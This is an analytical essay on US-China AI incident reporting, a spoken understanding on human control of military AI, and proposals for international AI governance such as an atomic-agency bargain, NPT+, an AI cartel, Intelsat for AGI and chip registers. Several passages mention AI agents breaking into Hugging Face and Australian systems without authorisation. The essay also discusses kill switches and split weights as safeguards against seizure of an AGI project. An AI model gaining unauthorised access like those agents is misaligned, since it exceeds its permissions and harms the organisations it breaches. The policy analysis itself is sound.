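American and Chinese officials have discussed an emergency channel for AI since 2023. At talks in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese delegation dismissed American fears of runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). The Trump administration then showed little interest. In the spring of 2026, the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments and revived the idea.

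China and the United States held their first formal dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security (Sedensky, *Bessent*, 2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington later that month, the two governments agreed on a continuing dialogue and a channel for incidents. The White House announced the agreement on 25 September, and Beijing announced it the next day.

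ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the US and Chinese announcements, which are almost identical. The White House describes a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" that would meet again by November, while Beijing describes an "AI Dialogue" that would meet in November. Trump claimed that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", as quoted in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

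The difference in names could matter later if the two sides disagree about which systems the channel covers, but for now the difference in detail matters more. Bessent expects the countries to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. China's public summary mentions only risks and benefits.

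Chinese commentators have been more specific than their government. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the two sides first define a "major risk" and then agree which incidents to report, how quickly, what information to share and what happens to a side that fails to report. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a system.

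The governments set the next exchange for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. It is unclear whether the exchange went ahead.

Because the dialogue is held within the trade talks, a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. A Chinese delegation has already turned one AI meeting into an argument about export controls. On the other hand, trade officials from the two countries meet often, and neither side wants those meetings to stop.

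### How a warning would reach the other side

Companies have no duty to report incidents into the channel. For a warning to reach the other country, a developer would have to notice the problem and tell its government, and officials would have to judge it serious enough to contact their counterparts. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents.

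The accord doesn't provide a channel for reporting incidents. A 2025 California law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, usually within 15 days, but a warning to a nuclear-armed rival can't wait that long. China's government can already order its companies to cooperate with state security, so it may find it easier than Washington to collect reports. American officials would still have to trust Beijing to pass those reports on.

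The Hugging Face attack shows that even a strict reporting rule might not produce a fast warning. The agents attacked between 11 and 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). If the target had been a Chinese ministry and US law had required OpenAI to report within an hour of finding out, Beijing would still have waited a week after the attack ended for a warning. In the meantime, it would have had good reason to suspect the US government. The channel therefore depends on developers monitoring their own models well, which they promised to do under the accord.

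The two sides also need a threshold for using the channel. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian break-in would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

A low threshold for reporting incidents would give officials practice and help them spot patterns before anyone was hurt. It would also require more disclosures, and the other side could learn from each one about a model's abilities or a network's weaknesses. A government that fears this will interpret a low threshold narrowly, so a high one may produce more honest reports.

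EconoTimes reported in mid-November that public statements still didn't specify who would staff the channel, what counts as a reportable incident or what either side should do after an alert. The last omission may be the most dangerous. If one side says a rogue agent caused an attack, the other has to decide whether to believe it, and a government that had attacked on purpose would say the same thing. The developer's logs might show whether the claim is true, but they are commercial secrets and could reveal how the model works. Companies would have to help design a way to share enough of the logs, perhaps by agreeing in advance which records an outside expert may inspect.

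### An unwritten understanding on military decisions

The September announcements did not cover weapons. Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, and the next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. The agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

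Without a text, the agreement can only be interpreted through Bessent's wording, which varied within one interview. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that no major operation "should be launched without a human being involved".

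The broadest version would require human involvement even when a single drone selects a target. The narrowest would let a general order an operation and leave every later choice to autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's own directive on these weapons requires more than that. Any version would be more valuable in writing, because officers in both countries could then train to follow it.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their adversaries. He warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. An understanding about launching operations would not prevent that reliance, because the commander would still formally be in charge.

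Companies are not part of the understanding, although they design the screens on which commanders see AI recommendations. It is encouraging that the leaders of two rival states agreed on a principle that their diplomats have resisted putting into a treaty. However, they gave up very little by agreeing, since neither leader is likely to want software to start a war without his approval.

### American opposition to global rules

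On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He also said AI has "some bad elements" that need careful management. According to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, Fox News reported the same day that Trump had said both he and Xi want regulations.

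The US government has been more consistent at the United Nations. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejects centralised international control of AI. The United States later voted against the General Assembly's talks on military AI and did not attend them.

These positions are compatible with the incident channel with China. Other countries can outvote the United States in the General Assembly on a technology in which it leads, but in a bilateral dialogue it agrees only to what it chooses and can leave. The channel also does not limit what either country builds. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks September's modest results may be close to the most the relationship allows.

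China presents itself as a supporter of global cooperation. Xi has said that AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and has offered to help developing countries build their own capabilities. But China has not endorsed a REAIM text since 2023, including the most detailed international text on military AI.

A channel between two countries is easier to set up than a global one, and most frontier developers are in the US and China. The channel's weakness is that these developers' models can also cause damage in countries outside it. Australia, for example, suffered one of the break-ins that made the channel seem urgent but is not part of it. The Australian government could adopt the idea on its own by requiring any AI company that sells to its ministries to report such break-ins to it directly.

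## Proposals for jointly owned AI institutions

Some researchers want institutions in which several countries share advanced AI, decision-making power over it, or ownership of the systems. These would go further than the incident channel between Washington and Beijing, which leaves both governments free to build what they like and developers in control of their own models. The designs borrow mostly from nuclear diplomacy and the early satellite industry. Several are aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do nearly all economically useful work at least as well as people. Any of them would also affect what armed forces could build and buy.

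### An atomic agency for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) helps countries use nuclear technology for civilian purposes and inspects their plants to check that they aren't diverting material to weapons. It supports the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and get help with nuclear energy in return. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

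*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022, preliminary draft) analyses a similar bargain between two states racing to develop AI. The leader shares some of its discoveries, and the laggard stops pursuing the most dangerous kind of AI. Both save money by not duplicating research. The laggard also gets technology that the leader has already tested, and the leader has less reason to deploy risky systems early.

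Paying the laggard to stay out of the race wouldn't work as well as sharing discoveries with it. Suppose the laggard could catch up if it raced now, but not if it waited three years. The leader would have reason to pay for three years and then stop. The laggard can foresee this, so it would refuse the deal. A single large payment would also fail, because the laggard could take the money and race anyway. Shared discoveries keep the laggard close enough to start racing again, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing.

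The bargain depends on the gap between the two states. The leader may have no need to offer the laggard anything if the gap is too wide, and the laggard may prefer to try to win if the gap is very narrow. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards for winning are high, a deal is possible only between these extremes. US chip controls are meant to widen the gap with China, so they could make a deal possible or, if they widened it too much, remove Washington's reason to offer one.

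In this model the players are states, which own their discoveries and can give them away. In the United States, the discoveries belong to companies such as OpenAI and Google. The government would have to buy them or compel the companies to share them with a foreign competitor. The IAEA is a poor precedent for this, because governments developed nuclear technology themselves. Only states vote in the IAEA, so copying its structure would also leave companies without a vote.

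### Non-proliferation with rules for the powerful

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) starts from the same treaty but proposes a design, called NPT+, that concentrates on keeping dangerous technology within a small group of countries. Members would keep their own AI programmes, agree on norms for using AI, and prevent other countries from acquiring the most dangerous technology. In return, the excluded countries would share in the economic benefits, for instance by using models over the internet without holding the weights.

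NPT+ involves no joint ownership, and the major powers set the rules. Companies keep their technology but lose some foreign customers. Governments check compliance mainly by tracking goods that cross borders, which is less intrusive than inspecting activity inside a country. The norms of use might require members to disclose only their military doctrines. The unwritten understanding between Trump and Xi on human involvement in military decisions is roughly this kind of norm.

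A leading state has good reason to join a regime that leaves its own programme alone, because the regime protects its lead. It also has less to fear from cheating, since the tenth country to get a weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first. Emery-Xu and colleagues found no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology when they had no ready substitute for it. A regime that leaves their programmes alone is therefore much easier to start than one that restricts them.

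An agreement to withhold technology from some countries is hard to maintain. Companies want to sell to the excluded countries, as Nvidia's lobbying over China shows, and governments tend to overlook violations by their friends. After the Cold War, the looser Wassenaar Arrangement replaced CoCom, the strict Western committee on technology exports.

NPT+ also works best if extra capability eventually stops adding much military advantage. Once the United States and the Soviet Union could each retaliate after a nuclear attack, more warheads added little, so they could agree to limit them. If each improvement in AI instead brings a larger military advantage, the club's members will keep racing one another. NPT+ could then keep AI weapons from dozens of smaller countries without making war between the United States and China any less likely.

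### A cartel that marks military AI

Political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" in which leading states and companies would agree on standards that make military AI easy to distinguish from civilian AI. The cartel wouldn't limit how much military AI a member could build. The proposal appears in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House and the think tank RAND.

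Rockets illustrate why this might help. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space launchers in similar ways. By the 1970s they had put missiles in hardened underground silos to survive an attack, while space launchers stayed above ground. This made missiles much easier to identify, although nobody did it for the sake of arms control. Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to make military and civilian systems harder to tell apart unless governments intervene. An army could turn a crop-monitoring drone into a scout by changing its software, and a crewless warship might look like a cargo vessel.

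The cartel Vaynman and Volpe propose could require a cryptographic mark in every military model, separate chips or networks for military work, and understandable explanations of a system's reasoning. Auditors would check that these features exist and work. Countries outside the cartel would face stricter rules and have to adopt the same standards to buy members' military AI or receive security guarantees. Vaynman and Volpe leave the exact requirements to a later study. They also don't propose a voting rule, so it is unclear how much power the companies would have.

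They argue that companies would join for commercial reasons. Some timber companies pay for certification because retailers demand it, and American chemical makers supported inspections to protect their exports. Governments could also make compliance cheaper by doing some of the checking themselves, as customs agencies do in the Kimberley Process, which keeps conflict diamonds out of the trade.

The cartel avoids one of the disputes that ended Anthropic's work for the Pentagon, because a mark on a model doesn't restrict what a commander does with it. Armed forces already run some models on separate classified networks. It would be harder to persuade them to accept separate designs. They buy commercial models partly because civilian customers have paid for most of the development, and a purely military model would lose that advantage.

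### How Intelsat's members shared ownership and votes

Intelsat, founded in 1964, built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, which its members owned jointly. The research organisation Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* in 2025. The paper presents Intelsat as evidence that countries can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value.

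Each member's share determined what it paid, what it owned and how many votes it had. The founding treaty, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), put the initial cost at $200 million. The United States had about 61%, so its part of the bill was $122 million. (Forethought gives 60.1%, but that doesn't fit the guaranteed minimum of 50.5% that it also reports.)

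New members could together receive up to 17%, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, so the US share could fall from 61% to about 50.6% (61% × 0.83). Important decisions, such as the type of satellite, needed the votes of the largest member plus 12.5 more. The United States therefore needed support from other members, although they could never outvote it. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 votes between them at the start, so at least one European country had to agree. For some early decisions, the extra votes needed fell to 8.5 if the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, so the Europeans could not block them forever.

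Intelsat's second agreement took effect in 1973. Under its voting rules, which Japan's space agency (JAXA) published as *Article IX*, no governor on the board could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors who together held two-thirds of the votes, or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes.

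| | Opening shares, 1964 | Newcomers at their 17% limit | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61% | 50.6% | At most 40% |
| Votes needed for important decisions | 73.5% | 63.1% | 66.7%, or all but three governors |
| Partner votes the US needed | 12.5% | 12.5% | At least 26.7%, or all but three governors |
| Could the partners outvote the US? | No | No | Yes, if it had fewer than three allies on the board |

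If American use of the satellites would justify 50% of the votes on a board of 21 governors, the US governor keeps 40% and the other 20 each get an extra half percentage point. If the United States and two allies oppose a plan, the remaining 18 governors can still adopt it. If a third ally joins the opposition, the four can block the plan.

The United States accepted this decline because it cared most about the early decisions. It was behind in the space race but ahead in communications satellites, and it wanted a quick success that would also win influence in developing countries. The telephone company AT&T had planned a system that would mainly serve rich countries. The US government preferred satellites that stay above a fixed point on the equator, because they needed simpler ground stations and could cover poorer countries too, and its large initial share helped it get them.

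American officials also expected their technological lead to shrink, which would have strengthened the Europeans' bargaining position anyway. They got favourable terms at once by promising to renegotiate later. The smaller share also saved the United States money, because other countries paid more of the cost. At 50.6%, the American part of the original $200 million would have been $101 million.

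Companies had a larger role in Intelsat than in the chemical weapons treaty. Governments could let a public or private company hold their share. The United States chose COMSAT, a private company it had created for the purpose, which cast the American votes and managed the satellites until the 1970s. When bids were otherwise equal, Intelsat tried to spread contracts among member countries according to their shares. It achieved global coverage in 1969 and remained an intergovernmental body until it was privatised in 2001.

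### Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) draws on this history to propose a draft treaty, which Forethought describes as unfinished. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are important to the chip industry. China could join later.

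The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would own 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries that follow the rules, and later members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23%. Companies would receive profits but no votes, so they would have less formal power than COMSAT had. Members would agree to ban frontier training outside the project unless the project gave permission.

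The United States could settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought's summary also requires the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, but its draft treaty omits this condition. If companies bought the entire 23% and their shares didn't count as votes, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, and under the draft treaty could make major decisions alone. With the extra condition, it would need the support of at least five of its eight partners, regardless of their shares.

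Forethought thinks the United States might join to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips while keeping most of the control. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment, and some countries might threaten to attack data centres, much as in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Forethought admits that many of these threats seem unlikely today but expects them to become more plausible if governments believe AGI is close.

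American companies are a bigger obstacle than the voting rules. A US government that dislikes being outvoted might accept a body in which it has a majority, but it would find it much harder to tell several of the country's most valuable companies to stop training their best models. AT&T lost only a plan in the 1960s, whereas these companies already have products and customers.

### Checking chips and data centres

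Restrictions on who may train advanced AI are easier to check than restrictions on its use, because training needs so many chips. Forethought proposes a limit of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for training outside the project, which members could adjust as methods improve. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision often used for training. If a developer gets 40% of that speed in practice, reaching the limit would take 100,000 of these chips about 290 days, which is hard to hide from someone who knows where the chips are.

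Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a register that records each chip when it changes hands. Inspectors would visit data centres and compare serial numbers with the register, but they wouldn't have to check every chip. If a company had secretly moved 1% of a large stock, a random check of 300 serial numbers would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. The register could begin at the factories, because few companies make advanced chips.

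A register shows how much computing a company could do, but not what it did. In 2023 the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a digital fingerprint of a model's weights during training. The developer would keep records of the training run, and an inspector could later use them to repeat a short part of the run and check that the fingerprints match.

Companies would have to reveal more with each step. The register would list how many chips they own and where, and competitors could infer something about their plans from this. To repeat part of a training run, inspectors would need access to some of the data and code. They could do this on a secure computer that both they and the developer trust, but building one is still a research problem.

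Any register is vulnerable to smuggling. Smugglers may have brought 140,000 chips into China in 2024. If all of them were as fast as an H100 and someone gathered them in one place, they could complete the same training run in about seven months. A register would also do little about chips sold before it began.

Chip checks are even less useful for controlling military use, because an army can run a finished model on few chips and switch those chips freely between civilian and military work. They therefore suit NPT+ and Intelsat for AGI, which limit who has advanced AI, much better than the cartel, which has to identify what the AI is used for.

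### Will states open their military programmes?

Vaynman and Volpe argue against an AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency because inspections thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much else about the host country. An inspector at a nuclear power plant learns little about the country's tanks or aircraft, but AI is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces, and its military and civilian versions often look the same.

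Stafford and Trager reply that a bargain can survive even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly. They also think a leader would struggle to profit from discoveries while hiding them, because its products would reveal them. That argument is fair for commercial AI but much weaker for an army, which can benefit from a secret discovery without selling anything.

NPT+ avoids the objection because it doesn't require the major powers to open their programmes, but it leaves those programmes almost unrestrained. The objection is a more serious problem for the cartel. An army that wanted to cheat could use an unmarked civilian model instead of a marked targeting system. To catch it, auditors would have to search military computers, which is the kind of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe say states won't accept. They concede that the cartel can work only if cheating brings a small and short-lived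 advantage and the rules don't expose sensitive information, but the chapter doesn't explain how to bring about those conditions.

The original Intelsat never faced this problem because armed forces built their own satellite systems. Forethought suggests limiting full access to close allies, which would make the project easier to run but leave out China. It also hopes that AI might one day help check that nobody uses the shared models for military purposes, but considers this far from certain, so it has no reliable answer yet.

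### Will companies surrender trade secrets?

Companies would have to give up the most under an atomic agency, because the leader would be sharing their discoveries. Stafford and Trager suggest that the leader could share everything up to a certain date, which would protect its newest work, but they do not propose a way to compensate the companies. Companies would give up the least under NPT+, since they could sell access to a model without handing over the weights.

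Vaynman and Volpe reply that companies would earn more by joining the cartel than by staying out. This is plausible for a mark or a separate network, which an auditor could check without learning how the model works. It is less convincing for audits of the places where companies develop their models. Vaynman and Volpe accept that effective checks on the underlying models would probably expose algorithms and training data, so they don't want to control those models directly.

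Under Forethought's plan, the project would hire one or more companies to build AGI but would own the resulting models. The companies could buy shares and work on training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. A company that had fallen behind might welcome this, but the leading company would be giving up its best chance of beating everyone else. The plan relies more on compelling the leader to join than on persuading it, because under the treaty its government would have banned it from continuing alone.

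### Could a joint body become too powerful?

One of Forethought's main doubts about its own proposal is that a single project with the world's best AI would be tempting to seize, especially for the country that hosts half of its data centres. Forethought wants the founders' leaders to have access to switches that can shut the data centres down. It would also split the encrypted weights among the founders, so nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds. The project would train its models not to be loyal to any one country or person.

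These are serious safeguards, but they might fail when the founders most need them. American troops could take over a data centre in Texas and disconnect the switch. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy, but the model has to be decrypted somewhere before anyone can use it. If each founder could use the switch alone, New Zealand could halt a project on which its larger partners had spent heavily.

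Emery-Xu and colleagues consider an international monopoly on the most advanced AI as an alternative to NPT+. The monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than NPT+ but might erode national sovereignty. NPT+ would spread power among a few states, but the researchers admit that it probably can't avoid dividing the world into countries with and without advanced AI. Sharing the economic benefits would soften this division but wouldn't give the excluded countries any say.

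Vaynman and Volpe recognise that rules written by today's AI leaders could keep out new competitors, but they treat this mainly as a reason for the leaders to take part. They offer no safeguard for smaller companies or civilians in countries outside the cartel. Unlike the private security code, none of the four designs gives civil society a vote.

The atomic agency would work best for a strong laggard, which could threaten to resume racing if the leader abused its position. A country that was never in the race can't make that threat, so it would depend on the leader's goodwill.

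### Writing rules into defence contracts

Governments can also set rules for military AI in their purchase contracts, which require neither a treaty nor a jointly owned institution. A ministry could require test results before delivery, prompt reports of failures and the right to send an auditor. The supplier would have to impose the same terms on its subcontractors.

The Pentagon already does something similar for cybersecurity. Its standard terms require contractors to report many cyber incidents within 72 hours and to pass this duty to subcontractors that handle sensitive information. Breaking such terms can be expensive because US law lets the government recover three times its losses from a company that knowingly makes false claims for payment. In 2025, the arms maker Raytheon and two other companies agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had failed to meet cybersecurity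 requirements in its contracts.

Contracts deal well with two of the objections, because the armed forces don't have to open their programmes to foreigners, and a supplier can negotiate which secrets it reveals and charge for them. The main risk is the buyer's power, which the Pentagon used in 2026 to remove suppliers' limits on military use. Even if allies agreed on common terms, their contracts couldn't replace an agreement between adversaries.

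### Arms control led by AI researchers

Researchers can also act before their governments do. In 1975, after voluntarily pausing some experiments, biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules for combining genes from different organisms. In April 2018, more than 50 AI researchers said they would boycott KAIST, a South Korean university that had opened a research centre with the arms company Hanwha Systems. KAIST's president promised that the university would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control, and the researchers called off the boycott within days.

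Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this approach is strong enough for AI. It relies on the disapproval of other researchers, which matters less when the rewards for ignoring it are large. A university that depends on foreign colleagues is easier to shame than a company with a government customer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed a pledge in 2018 not to support the development of lethal autonomous weapons, but Google's Pentagon contract doesn't rule them out.

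Researchers may have more influence when they work out how to verify an agreement. In 1958, scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Geneva to study how to detect nuclear tests. In 1986, while the American and Soviet governments were still arguing about inspections, an American environmental group and the Soviet Academy of Sciences agreed to place earthquake sensors near both countries' test sites. American scientists were soon taking measurements in Kazakhstan, which showed that monitoring was possible without a treaty.

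American and Chinese AI researchers could work together to design and test inspections of chip registers and training records. They could practise on a published model in an ordinary university data centre, so that armies wouldn't have to open classified networks or companies reveal their latest work. A failed test would do little harm, and a successful one would give diplomats a specific method to negotiate over. The researchers would still need their governments' permission, because export controls and security laws restrict what they can share. They also couldn't make either army accept the inspections.
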